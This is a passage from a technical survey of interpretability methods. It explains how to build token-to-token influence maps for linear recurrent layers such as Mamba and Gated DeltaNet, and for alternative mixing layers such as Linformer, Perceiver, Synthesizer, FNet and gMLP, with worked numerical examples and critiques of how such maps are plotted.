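The map is still correct, because queries with identical weights also produce identical outputs. But equal rows at two positions do not imply that the queries were equal. The proof also does not extend to most of the linear layers in current language models, because they have no denominator. Without the division, the query $(0, 3)$ gets the weights 0, 3 and 2.4, which reflect its length. Han and colleagues' remedy also avoids the division. It subtracts the mean of the weights and adds $1/N$, for $N$ tokens. The rows still sum to one, and different queries again give different rows under the same kind of condition on the keys, but the weights can now be negative. Gated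 DeltaNet also loses the length of the query, because it rescales all queries to unit length before they reach the state.

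## From the core weights to a map of the whole layer

The core weights connect the values that enter a linear layer's recurrence to the readout that leaves it. The values already contain information from neighbouring tokens, and the readout still passes through a normalisation, a gate or both before it reaches the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A map from the layer's input tokens to its output therefore has to include the earlier mixing of tokens and any later normalisation or gating.

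### Steps before and after the recurrence

The short convolution before the recurrence is a learned weighted sum over the last few positions. A SiLU nonlinearity follows, $\mathrm{SiLU}(u) = u\,\sigma(u)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a typical DeltaNet layer. In that layer, the write strength $\beta_t$ skips the convolution, so it depends only on the current position, and the readout passes through a normalisation and an output projection without a gate. The output gate that Hatamizadeh and colleagues use in Gated DeltaNet-2 also has a SiLU, so its values can be negative, but never below about −0.28.

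The convolution in Gated DeltaNet covers only four positions, but according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), it supplies the local position information that softmax layers can get by rotating queries and keys. *Muir* (2026), which proposes another delta-rule layer, describes such local mixing as critical for recalling information from the context. In the earlier example "The keys to the cabinet", with one token per word, the value at "cabinet" mixes "keys", "to", "the" and "cabinet". A large core weight on "cabinet" could therefore mean that the layer has retrieved "keys", the word that decides between "is" and "are".

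An output gate near zero can cancel a whole row of the core map. The softmax layers of the hybrid Qwen3.5 have a sigmoid output gate too, so a plot of their softmax matrix also leaves out the gating step. *What Broke & Why* reports that a per-head gate of this kind cuts the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

### One matrix for the whole layer

Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2025), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write all these steps as matrices and multiply them together. They start from Mamba and leave out the linear maps at the layer's entrance and exit, because those act on each token separately. For one channel, with $x$ the column of its inputs at all positions, the layer becomes

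$$y = Hx, \qquad H = W' \hat{A}\, Z M$$

Each factor has one row and one column per token. The factors are easiest to read from right to left, the order in which the layer applies them.

$M$ is the convolution written as a matrix. Each row holds a shifted copy of the filter, so a filter $c$ of width $w$ gives $M_{lj} = c_{l-j}$ for the $w$ positions ending at $l$, and zero elsewhere. The filter is a learned parameter, so $M$ is the same for every text.

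$Z$ is the activation. SiLU multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input, so one can run the model, record the sigmoid at each position, and put these values on the diagonal of a matrix. This replaces a nonlinear function with a constant that is correct only for the text the model was run on.

$\hat{A}$ is the core matrix from the unrolled recurrence. Its step sizes and its vectors $B$ and $C$ also come from the actual run.

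$W'$ is the output gate, again a diagonal matrix of recorded values. Its $i$-th entry depends only on token $i$ and multiplies all of row $i$.

So $Z$, $\hat{A}$ and $W'$ are frozen at their observed values, while $M$ never varies. For a single pair of tokens the product is

$$H_{ij} = W'_i \sum_{l=j}^{\min(i,\,j+w-1)} \hat{A}_{il}\, Z_l\, c_{l-j}$$

Token $j$ gets credit for its own position and for the next $w-1$ positions, into which the convolution has copied it.

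The three-token delta-rule example shows how much this can change. The core weights at the third position were $-0.48$, $0.36$ and $0.8$. Suppose that in one value channel the convolution adds half of the current token to half of the previous one, the recorded sigmoids are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and the output gate at the third position is $-0.2$. Ignoring normalisation, the row develops as follows:

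| Factors included | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core weights, $\hat{A}$ | −0.48 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| With the activation, $\hat{A}Z$ | −0.36 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| With the convolution, $\hat{A}ZM$ | −0.045 | 0.235 | 0.10 |
| With the output gate, $H$ | 0.009 | −0.047 | −0.02 |

Token 3 has the largest core weight, but in the full row, token 2's weight is more than twice token 3's in magnitude. Token 1's weight has dropped almost to zero, and every weight has changed sign.

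Mamba-2 normalises its output after the gate, which adds another diagonal factor, $N$. Its diagonal entries are one divided by the spread of the head's output at each position, also frozen at the observed value. The paper's formula for this spread subtracts the mean first, but the layer uses root-mean-square normalisation, which does not, so implementations should take the statistic from the model's code. Zimerman and colleagues compare $N$ to the softmax denominator because both rescale whole rows, but $N$ controls the size of an output vector and does not make the weights sum to a fixed value.

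Zimerman and colleagues apply the same recipe to other layers, including Griffin, which has a simpler gated recurrence, and an early version of RWKV. The two delta-rule rows below extend it to the steps described above.

| Layer | Map of the whole layer | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | $W' \hat{A} Z M$ | |
| Mamba-2 | $N W' \hat{A} Z M$ | normalises after the gate |
| Griffin | $W' \hat{A} M$ | no activation between convolution and recurrence |
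| RWKV, early version | $W' \hat{A}$ | the paper ignores the mixing of each value with the previous token |
| DeltaNet | $N \hat{A} Z M$ | no output gate |
| Gated DeltaNet | $W' N \hat{A} Z M$ | normalises before the gate |

In the delta-rule layers, $M$ and $Z$ describe only the value path. Queries and keys also pass through convolutions, but the frozen $\hat{A}$ already includes their effects. Each head has a single core matrix but a separate $H$ for every value channel, because the filters, sigmoids and gates differ between channels.

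Apart from biases, which the paper drops, $Hx$ reproduces the observed output. It doesn't predict what would happen if a token changed, because the frozen factors would change as well. Nor does a token get any credit for opening or closing the gate. *DeltaTrace* handles this differently. It compares two runs and splits the change in a gated output $g\,o$ between the gate and the readout:

$$g_1 o_1 - g_0 o_0 = \bar{g}\,(o_1 - o_0) + \bar{o}\,(g_1 - g_0)$$

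where the bars are averages over the two runs. If the gate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the readout from 1 to 2, the output rises by 1.4, of which the readout gets 0.5 and the gate 0.9. A map with a frozen gate has no place for the 0.9.

### What the ablation measured

To test whether the extra factors improve the map, Zimerman and colleagues removed them one at a time from the map's formula, leaving the model unchanged. They used ViM-small, a vision version of Mamba, and scored the maps on ImageNet-Segmentation by how well the highlighted region matched the marked foreground object. The main measure, mean intersection-over-union (mIoU), is the area shared by the two regions as a percentage of the area they cover together.

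| Factors in the map | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.60 | 62.51 |
| Without the activation | 79.32 | 62.41 |
| Without the output gate | 75.11 | 55.78 |
| Without the convolution | 70.01 | 50.64 |
| Recurrence alone | 72.39 | 53.19 |
| Without the recurrence | 42.99 | 26.01 |

The recurrence matters most, and the activation hardly matters. The effects of the gate and the convolution aren't additive. Adding the convolution and activation to the recurrence raises mIoU by 2.6 points, and adding the gate and activation lowers it by 2.5, but adding all three raises it by 9.3. A map that includes only some of these components can therefore be worse than the core map, at least by mIoU.

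The size of the improvement also depends on how one uses the matrices. When Zimerman and colleagues used them directly as maps, the full form raised mIoU only from 45.09 to 47.28 over the recurrence-only matrices of Ali and colleagues, and pixel accuracy stayed practically the same. With an attribution method on top, mIoU rose from 54.24 to 62.51. (The recurrence-only map scores 53.19 in the ablation and 54.24 here, so differences of about a point probably don't mean much.)

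A more basic doubt about segmentation as a test is that a map scores well for covering the object, whether or not the model relied on all of it. Zimerman and colleagues observe that the convolution smooths the map. Objects in photographs are mostly connected regions, so some smoothing might improve the overlap even if it described the model no better. The paper's perturbation tests, which remove parts of the input, also favour the full form and are better evidence on this point. Still, the algebra is reason enough to include the convolution and the gate, because the layer applies them.

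### Token contributions as vectors

$H$ has two practical drawbacks. It ends before the output projection, which mixes the channels, and each channel in each layer has its own $H$, which makes far too many maps. A Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers with 2,048 channels each inside the recurrence, so a single text produces about 98,000 maps.

*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) avoids both by computing a vector for each pair of tokens instead of a number for each channel. This is easy in a softmax layer, where each head multiplies the value of token $j$ by a weight and the output projection is linear. Summing the projected results over all heads gives the vector that token $j$ contributes at position $i$. LaTIM constructs the corresponding vector $T_i(x_j)$ for Mamba.

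Let $p_{l \leftarrow j}$ be the part of the convolution's output at position $l$ that comes from token $j$. In the notation used here, LaTIM first collects everything from token $j$ that the recurrence delivers to position $i$, then applies the output gate $G_i$ and the output projection $W_o$:

$$v_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{l=j}^{\min(i,\,j+w-1)} \hat{A}_{il} \odot f(p_{l \leftarrow j}), \qquad T_i(x_j) = W_o\,(G_i \odot v_{i \leftarrow j})$$

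Here $\hat{A}_{il}$ holds one core weight per channel, and its diagonal entries include Mamba's direct path from input to output. For Mamba-2, the normalisation enters as a linear map fixed at its observed value, as $N$ does above. Pitorro and Treviso ignore the offset that some normalisations add, because it belongs to no token. An implementation that must reproduce the output exactly can keep these offsets in an extra column.

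The function $f$ is the activation. The contributions should add up to the layer's output, which requires $f$ applied to a sum to equal the sum of $f$ applied to its parts. SiLU does not have this property. For example, if two tokens contribute 2 and −1 to a position, the layer computes $\mathrm{SiLU}(1) = 0.73$, but $\mathrm{SiLU}(2) + \mathrm{SiLU}(-1) = 1.76 - 0.27 = 1.49$.

Pitorro and Treviso tried several approximations, including Taylor expansions of SiLU around zero. Applying SiLU to each part separately gave the smallest error in every layer, and LaTIM does this by default. They also trained a model that needs no approximation. They took a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 and, over roughly a billion tokens of web text, gradually replaced the SiLU after the convolution with the identity function, which makes the split exact. For comparison, they trained one model with ReLU instead and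 another that kept SiLU, then tested all the models on German-to-English translation.

| Activation after the convolution | Error, layers 0–16 | Error, layers 16–32 | Error, layers 32–48 | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, original model | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 83.4 |
| SiLU, further training | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 83.6 |
| ReLU | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 82.8 |
| None (identity) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 83.3 |

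COMET is a learned score for translation quality. Removing the activation lowered the score by only 0.3 points compared with the model given the same amount of further training. The result comes from one model size and one translation task, and it doesn't directly measure other abilities. Even an exact explanation of the retrained model doesn't explain the original, which may already be deployed.

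It is less clear whether the approximation is good enough without retraining. Pitorro and Treviso call the error minimal, and the maps from the approximate and exact versions matched reference word alignments about equally well. But the errors in the table are average differences in the layer's output, not percentages of it, so an error of 0.57 could be small or large depending on the size of the output. It is more than twice the error of the early layers.

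The frozen sigmoid of Zimerman and colleagues would also bring the reconstruction error to zero, and with no retraining. This would be consistent with LaTIM's own treatment of normalisation. It doesn't settle how much credit each token deserves, however, as the same two parts show:

| | Part 2 | Part −1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU applied to each part | 1.76 | −0.27 | 1.49 |
| Frozen sigmoid | 1.46 | −0.73 | 0.73 |
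| Change in the activation if this part were absent | 1.00 | −1.03 | −0.03 |

Contributions computed with the frozen sigmoid add up to the right total and, in this case, come closer to the effects of removal, but they don't match them. When a function is nonlinear, contributions can have the correct sum even if none of them equals the effect of removing its token. A reconstruction check catches implementation mistakes but can't replace an intervention.

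### Reducing a vector to a score

A map needs one number per pair of tokens, and Pitorro and Treviso offer three ways to get it, all from work on transformers.

The simplest is the length of the contribution, $\lVert T_i(x_j) \rVert$, which measures how much the token adds in any direction. ALTI looks at whether the contribution points towards the output $y_i$. It compares the output's size with and without the contribution, counts negative results as zero, and rescales each row to sum to one:

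$$C_{ij} \propto \max\!\left(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1\right)$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. ALTI-Logit multiplies the contribution by the output embedding of the predicted word, so the score is the amount by which the contribution raises or lowers that word's logit, its score before the model converts scores to probabilities. It then traces these amounts back through the earlier layers to the input tokens.

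These can disagree about which token matters. Take three contributions in two dimensions, $(3, 0)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -1)$, which add up to $(3, 1)$, and an output embedding of $(0, 1)$:

| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3.00 | 2.24 | 1.41 |
| ALTI | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Effect on the logit, this layer only | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Token 1 ranks highest by length and by ALTI, but has no direct effect on the predicted word. Token 3 works against the prediction, and ALTI removes it from the map. ALTI's rows sum to one, a convenient property of softmax attention, but partly because ALTI discards whatever opposes the output. Length and ALTI suit questions about how a layer mixes tokens. For questions about a particular prediction, only the directional score is much use, and even that leaves out how later layers change the token's contribution, unless one traces the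 contribution through them.

### Choices in drawing the map

With either $H$ or the contribution vectors in hand, several choices remain that can alter the picture as much as the choice of method.

Contributions are still safer than weights for comparing tokens, but reducing each contribution to its length loses its sign. The sign is meaningful only relative to a direction in the output, and a word's output embedding is often the natural direction.

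A map of the whole layer should add the heads' vectors before taking the length, because the layer adds its heads together through the output projection. Suppose one head contributes $(1, 0)$ from a token and another contributes $(-1, 0)$. Averaging their lengths gives 1, even though the two contributions cancel in the layer's output. Averaging absolute weights over channels has the same problem, while averaging signed weights can cancel unrelated channels. For a question about one head, it's better not to combine at all.

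Then there is the colour scale. In the comparison that Zimerman and colleagues published, each language model processed a prompt of 32 tokens. They plotted the transformer's weights after the softmax. For Mamba, RWKV and Griffin they took absolute values and applied min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest entry of the matrix and divides by the range, so that the entries run from 0 to 1. They conclude that the implicit matrices resemble those of transformers. But consider the following two matrices:

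$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.8 & 0 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} -0.008 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.004 & -0.008 & 0 \\ 0.0048 & 0.0036 & 0.008 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries of the second are a hundred times smaller, and three of its six weights have the opposite sign. After taking absolute values and applying min-max scaling, both become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.45 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

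A layer that passes on a lot of information now looks identical to one that passes on almost none. If the scaling covers only the entries on and below the diagonal, it also turns the smallest weight, 0.36, into 0, as if there were no connection, and 0.4 into 0.09.

A colour scale with zero in the middle and one colour for each sign avoids most of this if all the maps being compared share the same limits. Weak maps will then look pale, as they should. If a few large entries make everything else invisible, clipping the scale at a stated value distorts the comparison less than rescaling each map separately.

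Scaling each row separately is reasonable for comparing how much one position draws on each earlier token. Signed rows can be divided by the sum of their absolute values, since their plain sum may be close to zero. In the map of a single channel, however, row scaling also removes the magnitudes of the output gate and the normalisation, because $W'$ and $N$ multiply whole rows. A position whose gate is almost closed then looks as active as any other.

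The same algebra helps explain the gate's effect in the ablation. For image models, Zimerman and colleagues draw the classification token's row. Within one channel, the gate multiplies that whole row by a single number, which can't change the outline of the highlighted region. The 6.7 points of mIoU that the gate added must therefore have come from how the method weighted channels against each other or combined layers.

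## Layers that mix tokens through learned or fixed patterns

Layers with learned global mixing combine tokens through shared slots or fixed patterns. We can still write a token-to-token matrix for most of them, but its entries may describe groups of tokens, or positions, rather than the words or image patches of a particular input. Most of these designs process the whole input at once, so the sums below run over all $N$ tokens rather than only the earlier ones.

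### Compressed attention

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Linformer*, shorten the list of keys and values before comparing it with the queries. A learned matrix $E$ turns the $N$ keys into $k$ slots, a second matrix $F$ does the same for the values, and softmax attention runs over the slots:

$$O = \bar P\,(F V), \qquad \bar P = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(E K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

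A tool that saves "the attention matrix" of such a layer will save $\bar P$, which has one column per slot. To get back to tokens, one has to multiply by the value projection:

$$A = \bar P F, \qquad A_{ij} = \sum_{s=1}^{k} \bar P_{is}\, F_{sj}$$

Suppose a layer has two slots, the first averaging tokens 1 and 2 and the second averaging tokens 3 and 4. If a query puts weight 0.8 on the first slot and 0.2 on the second, the token weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Every query gives tokens 1 and 2 equal weight because they share a slot. The map is correct, because the layer does treat their values alike, but the weight of 0.4 on token 2 is not evidence that the layer selected it, since token 2 may have that weight only because it shares a slot with token 1.

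Averaging is one option that Wang and colleagues allow. Their standard projection is an unconstrained learned matrix, so its entries can be negative. Suppose the first slot holds the value of token 1 minus half the value of token 2:

| Value projection | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each slot averages two tokens | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| First slot is $v_1 - 0.5\,v_2$ | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

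The slot weights are the same softmax weights in both rows. They are non-negative and sum to one, but multiplying them by $F$ can produce weights that are negative or don't sum to one.

Every row of $A$, for every text, is a mixture of the same $k$ rows of $F$. With 512 tokens and 128 slots, 128 numbers determine all 512 weights in a row. Linformer trained nearly as well as an ordinary transformer in this setting. A token whose column in $F$ is zero has no weight in $A$, but its key still enters the slots through $E$ and could change which slots a query selects.

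The spectrum plots in the Linformer paper show the softmax matrices of RoBERTa, an ordinary pretrained transformer, rather than Linformer's own maps. Wang and colleagues averaged the singular values of these matrices over 10,000 sentences and found most of the information in the largest few. This is a reason to expect that compression will lose little accuracy, but it doesn't show that $\bar P F$ resembles the softmax map for the same text. The survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) points out that a causal mask is hard to maintain because the slots combine tokens from the whole sequence. The method therefore suits encoders better than text generators.

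Nyströmformer also compresses, but its map keeps more detail about single tokens. Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Nyströmformer*, divide the sequence into segments and average the queries and keys in each one, which gives a small set of landmark queries $\tilde Q$ and landmark keys $\tilde K$. The map is a product of three matrices:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q \tilde K^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) U^{+}\, \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q K^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad U = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q \tilde K^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

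Here $U^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $U$, which the layer approximates with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. All three softmax matrices are positive, but an inverse usually has negative entries. With two landmarks and

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U^{+} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

a query with weights 0.9 and 0.1 on the landmark keys gets 1.3 and −0.3 after the middle step. If the landmark queries have the weights (0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125) and (0.083, 0.083, 0.083, 0.75) on four tokens, the final row is 0.46, 0.46, 0.14 and −0.06. The row still sums to one, as it must when $U$ has an exact inverse, so a check of the row sums would not reveal the negative weight. Tokens 3 and 4 share a segment and nevertheless get different weights, because the third matrix uses the individual keys.

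The map to inspect is the product of the three matrices. The design approximates $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})$, but the trained model never uses that matrix, even though it can be computed from the same queries and keys. Xiong and colleagues compare the two maps for one example in a figure and call the patterns "quite similar", but they report no measure of the difference. Their layer also adds a convolution of the values to the output, so a complete map needs a second, banded matrix for that path.

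### Slots filled from the input

The Perceiver gathers information from the input into a small set of learned vectors called latents. *Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) uses 512 latents as queries and all 50,176 pixels of an image as keys and values. Each latent receives a weighted average of pixel values, and a transformer then processes the latents. The best ImageNet model performs these two steps eight times.

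The weights from latents to pixels form a proper softmax map, and they depend on the image. If a layer also wrote the slots back to the tokens, multiplying the two weight matrices would give a token-to-token map, as $\bar P F$ does. In the Perceiver, the second step is a deep transformer, so the map is exact only as far as the latents. Multiplying the transformer's softmax matrices together ignores the size of the values and everything in the feed-forward layers, an omission that *LIG* (2026) criticises in ordinary transformers.

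Jaegle and colleagues could often recognise the dog from their sample photograph in maps from the first round, but maps from later rounds showed a tartan pattern. Models with learned position encodings did not produce this pattern, so Jaegle and colleagues attribute it at least partly to the wave-shaped position features in the input. The later maps mostly reflect these position features rather than the content of the image.

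Jaegle and colleagues also drew the maps before the softmax, because its outputs were "very sparse and hard to interpret". The resulting pictures are easier to read, but they show scores instead of weights. Two pixels with scores of 10 and 5 differ by a factor of two in such a plot, while their weights after the softmax differ by a factor of about 148. A dog might therefore stand out in the plot even though its pixels contribute almost nothing. Their discussion of the maps includes no test of whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction.

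*Dynamic Query Selection for Fast Visual Perceiver* (2022) averaged each latent's attention weights over the CIFAR-10 validation images. In a model with 64 latents, each latent's average concentrated on a single image patch. Softmax weights are never negative, so this can happen only if the weights for nearly every image concentrate on that same patch. The model's first step was therefore almost the same for all inputs, and the paper describes the result as very similar to an ordinary vision transformer. Training with some latents masked produced quite different maps. Whether a latent corresponds to an object, a region or a fixed position seems to depend on the training set-up, so it needs to be checked for each model.

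Fastformer goes further and pools the whole sequence into one vector. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Fastformer*, first average all queries with softmax weights $\lambda_l$, which come from a learned scoring vector. They multiply this global query elementwise with every key and average the results with a second set of softmax weights $\mu_j$. The global vector $c$ then scales each token's value:

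$$c = \sum_{l}\sum_{j} \lambda_l\, \mu_j\; q_l \odot k_j, \qquad o_i = W\,(c \odot v_i) + q_i$$

The value $v_j$ stays at position $j$. Other positions receive information about token $j$ only through its query and key, and all of them receive the same $c$. A square map would repeat one row $N$ times, so a more accurate plot has two bars per token, one for $\lambda$ and one for $\mu$. The two bars have to be read together, because each term of $c$ belongs to a pair of tokens. If $q_l$ is zero in some component, the pair $(l, j)$ adds nothing to that component of $c$, however large $\mu_j$ is.

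### Slots that hold a learned memory

The memory slots in external attention contain no information from the input. The layer, described in *Beyond Self-attention* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2021), compares each pixel's vector with the rows of a learned key memory $M_k$ and returns a weighted sum of the rows of a learned value memory $M_v$. A memory of 64 rows worked well. The weights connect pixels to memory rows, and multiplying them by anything else will not produce a pixel-to-pixel map, because the summed vectors are parameters.

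With an ordinary softmax over the memory rows, each pixel's output would depend on that pixel alone. Guo and colleagues instead normalise twice, first over all pixels for each memory row and then over the rows for each pixel. The first step lets pixels affect each other. For example, with two pixels, two memory rows and all four exponentiated scores equal to 1, pixel 1 has weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If pixel 2 changes and its exponentiated score for the first row rises to 9, the first step divides pixel 1's scores by 10 and 2, giving 0.1 and 0.5, and the second rescales these to 0.17 and 0.83. Pixel 1 now draws mostly on the second row, even though only pixel 2 changed.

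This side route might account for much of the layer's benefit. On PASCAL VOC, a segmentation dataset, a network without any attention scored 75.7% mIoU. Adding external attention with 64 rows and a plain softmax gave 75.3%, and double normalisation raised this to 77.4%. With self-attention, double normalisation raised the score only from 76.2% to 76.6%. Double normalisation also makes the weights less sensitive to the scale of the input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exchange between pixels. The published maps don't show this exchange.

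Guo and colleagues plot the weights of one memory row at a time as a heat map over the image. They observe that these maps focus on "meaningful objects or background" and that different rows highlight different regions. Such a map shows where a learned pattern is active, much like a plot of a single feature in a convolutional network. It does not show how one part of the image influences another, and the paper has no experiment that removes a row to see which predictions change.

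### Patterns that are the same for every input

Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) asked in *Synthesizer* how much models need to compare queries with keys. In their random Synthesizer, the map is $A = \mathrm{softmax}(R)$, where $R$ is a randomly initialized parameter matrix that is either trained or kept fixed. Each head has one map, which it uses for every input.

| Self-attention weights | Translation, BLEU | Language modelling, perplexity | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
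|---|---|---|---|---|
| From queries and keys | 27.67 | 38.21 | 83.5 | 70.3 |
| Learned, same for all inputs | 27.27 | 40.60 | 75.1 | 61.1 |
| Random, never trained | 23.89 | 50.52 | – | – |

Higher scores are better, except for perplexity. English-to-German translation hardly suffered, but the experiment replaced only self-attention, so the attention weights between the two languages still depended on the sentences. The losses were large on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks. Tay and colleagues attribute this to the many tasks that join two sentences into one input, where the model has to compare words across the sentences. On single-sentence sentiment classification, the fixed pattern lost only one point.

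They also plotted the language model's learned weights and found a local window that closely resembled the maps of a trained transformer. A map can therefore look sensible, with more weight on nearby words, yet contain no information about the text. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports a related result for ordinary transformers, whose attention plots still looked linguistically structured after the experimenters shuffled the token embeddings or added noise to the attention scores. A quick check for any layer is to average its maps over many inputs of the same length and compare the average with the map in question. If the two are nearly equal, the map shows the layer's general pattern rather than anything specific to that input.

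FNet does without learned weights too. It replaces attention with a Fourier transform, and *FNet* (2021) interprets this as a way to give the feed-forward layers access to all tokens. For a simplified version that transforms only the sequence dimension, *FNetAR* (2021) writes the mixing as a fixed matrix, with weights $\cos(2\pi ij/N)/\sqrt{N}$ if positions count from zero. For four tokens this is

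$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second and fourth tokens receive identical mixtures of the first and third, and only the residual stream distinguishes them. The original FNet also transforms the hidden dimension, so a single number per token pair can't describe the mixing. Token $j$ contributes $(\cos\theta_{ij}\, C - \sin\theta_{ij}\, S)\,x_j$ at position $i$, up to a constant, where $\theta_{ij} = 2\pi ij/N$ and $C$ and $S$ are the cosine and sine matrices of the hidden dimension. This map is exact and easy to compute, but it is the same for every FNet of that size, whether or not the model has been trained.

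MLP-Mixer belongs here only in part. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), in *MLP-Mixer*, alternate one small network that acts within each image patch with another that acts across patches. The second network has two layers of weights, which all channels share, as the survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021) describes. Between them is a nonlinearity, visible in the formula that *KRAFT* (2025), a system for merging geographic maps, gives for its own Mixer:

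$$X + W_2\, \sigma(W_1\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(X))$$

A token-mixing MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 X)$, where the rows of $X$ are tokens and $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity. The parameters are the same for all inputs, but the token-to-token weights depend on the input. Suppose one hidden unit computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and adds the result to token 3. If $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, tokens 1 and 2 have weights 1 and −1 in the output at token 3. If the two values are swapped, both weights are 0. The product $W_2 W_1$ omits the nonlinearity, so it gives 1 and −1 in both cases.

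Recording the scaling factors of MLP-Mixer's nonlinearity during a run, as for the SiLU in linear layers, gives an exact matrix for each channel in that run. ResMLP, a simpler relative, has a single fixed matrix because it uses only one layer of weights across patches. Tay and colleagues' description of random Synthesizers as a form of MLP-Mixer fits one linear layer of the Mixer but leaves out the nonlinearity.

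### Layers with partly fixed patterns

gMLP keeps a fixed matrix across positions but multiplies its result by a gate. *VeloxNet* (2026), which uses the unit in small image classifiers for embedded devices, writes it out. The layer splits each token's channels into two halves, $z$ and $z'$, and computes, for one channel,

$$o_i = z_i \left( \sum_j W_{ij}\, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(z')_j + b_i \right)$$

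The effective weight is $z_i W_{ij}$. The gate can strengthen, weaken or reverse a whole row, but it can't shift weight from one token to another. If token 2 has twice the weight of token 3 for one input, it has twice the weight for every input. *Pay Attention to MLPs* (2021), which introduced gMLP, notes that the unit's output contains products of up to two token features, while self-attention's output contains products of up to three. According to *gSwin* (2022), gMLP can learn shift-invariant features. Shift invariance would mean that $W_{ij}$ depends only on the distance between positions, which makes the layer a convolution.

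The Attention Free Transformer (AFT) lets the input change somewhat more. Zhai, Talbott and colleagues (2021), in *An Attention Free Transformer*, combine each key with a learned bias $w_{ij}$ for the pair of positions. For one channel, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are plain numbers,

$$A_{ij} = \sigma(q_i)\, \frac{\exp(k_j + w_{ij})}{\sum_l \exp(k_l + w_{il})}$$

They derive this form themselves and describe it as implicit attention with as many heads as channels. The weights are never negative, but each row sums to $\sigma(q_i)$ instead of one, so a strongly negative query can almost switch a channel off, which softmax attention can't do. The query doesn't affect which tokens the layer selects, because only the keys and the position biases determine the relative weights within a row. A token with a large key therefore counts for more at every position.

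| Layer | What the input can change in row $i$ |
|---|---|
| Random Synthesizer, FNet | Nothing |
| gMLP | The scale and sign of the whole row, through token $i$ |
| AFT | The scale of the row, through token $i$, and one factor per earlier or later token $j$, through its key |
| Dense Synthesizer | Every weight, but only through token $i$ |
| Softmax attention | Every weight, through both tokens |

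In the dense Synthesizer, another variant by Tay and colleagues, a small network turns the vector of token $i$ into a full row of weights. It produces a different map for each text, but replacing token $j$ with another word does not change $A_{ij}$. Its maps show which positions a token draws on, regardless of what those positions contain.

Zhai and colleagues plotted AFT's position biases and keys separately. In a convolutional version whose biases cover only a local window, the biases formed sparse, symmetric patterns. The keys, plotted over sample images, gradually turned into "object detectors" in deeper layers. Both observations rest on inspection. The bias plots show $\exp(w) - 1$, which is zero outside the window, but the keys still give positions there nonzero weight. Training a model with those outside weights forced to zero lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 80.8% to 79.9%, so the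 plots omit weights that contribute to accuracy. Training without the query lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. These experiments show which parts the architecture benefits from having during training, but they don't test whether a given map explains a given prediction.

AFT also connects these designs with the recurrent ones. According to *Efficient Attention Mechanisms for Large Language Models* (2025), RWKV replaced AFT's learned position biases with a penalty that grows steadily with distance, which turns the weighted sum into a recurrence that one can unroll.

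### Explaining one prediction

A map that is the same for every input cannot explain why a model classified one image as a dog and another as a cat. The two images differ in the values that the fixed weights multiply. If a row of weights is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and the values are 10, 0.5 and 1, the contributions are 1, 0.3 and 0.3, so the token with the smallest weight adds the most. With the values 1, 5 and 1, the contributions are 0.1, 3 and 0.3. A plot of $A_{ij} v_j$ is therefore specific to the input even when $A$ is not. For random Synthesizers and FNet, no other kind of mixing plot is specific to the input.

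*MRI-Based Brain Tumor Detection through an Explainable EfficientNetV2 and MLP-Mixer-Attention Architecture* (2025) places linear attention before each of the Mixer's two networks. The first module's weights describe how it combines regions of a scan, but the Mixer's first network then mixes information across patches again. A map of those weights alone would still leave out this second step.

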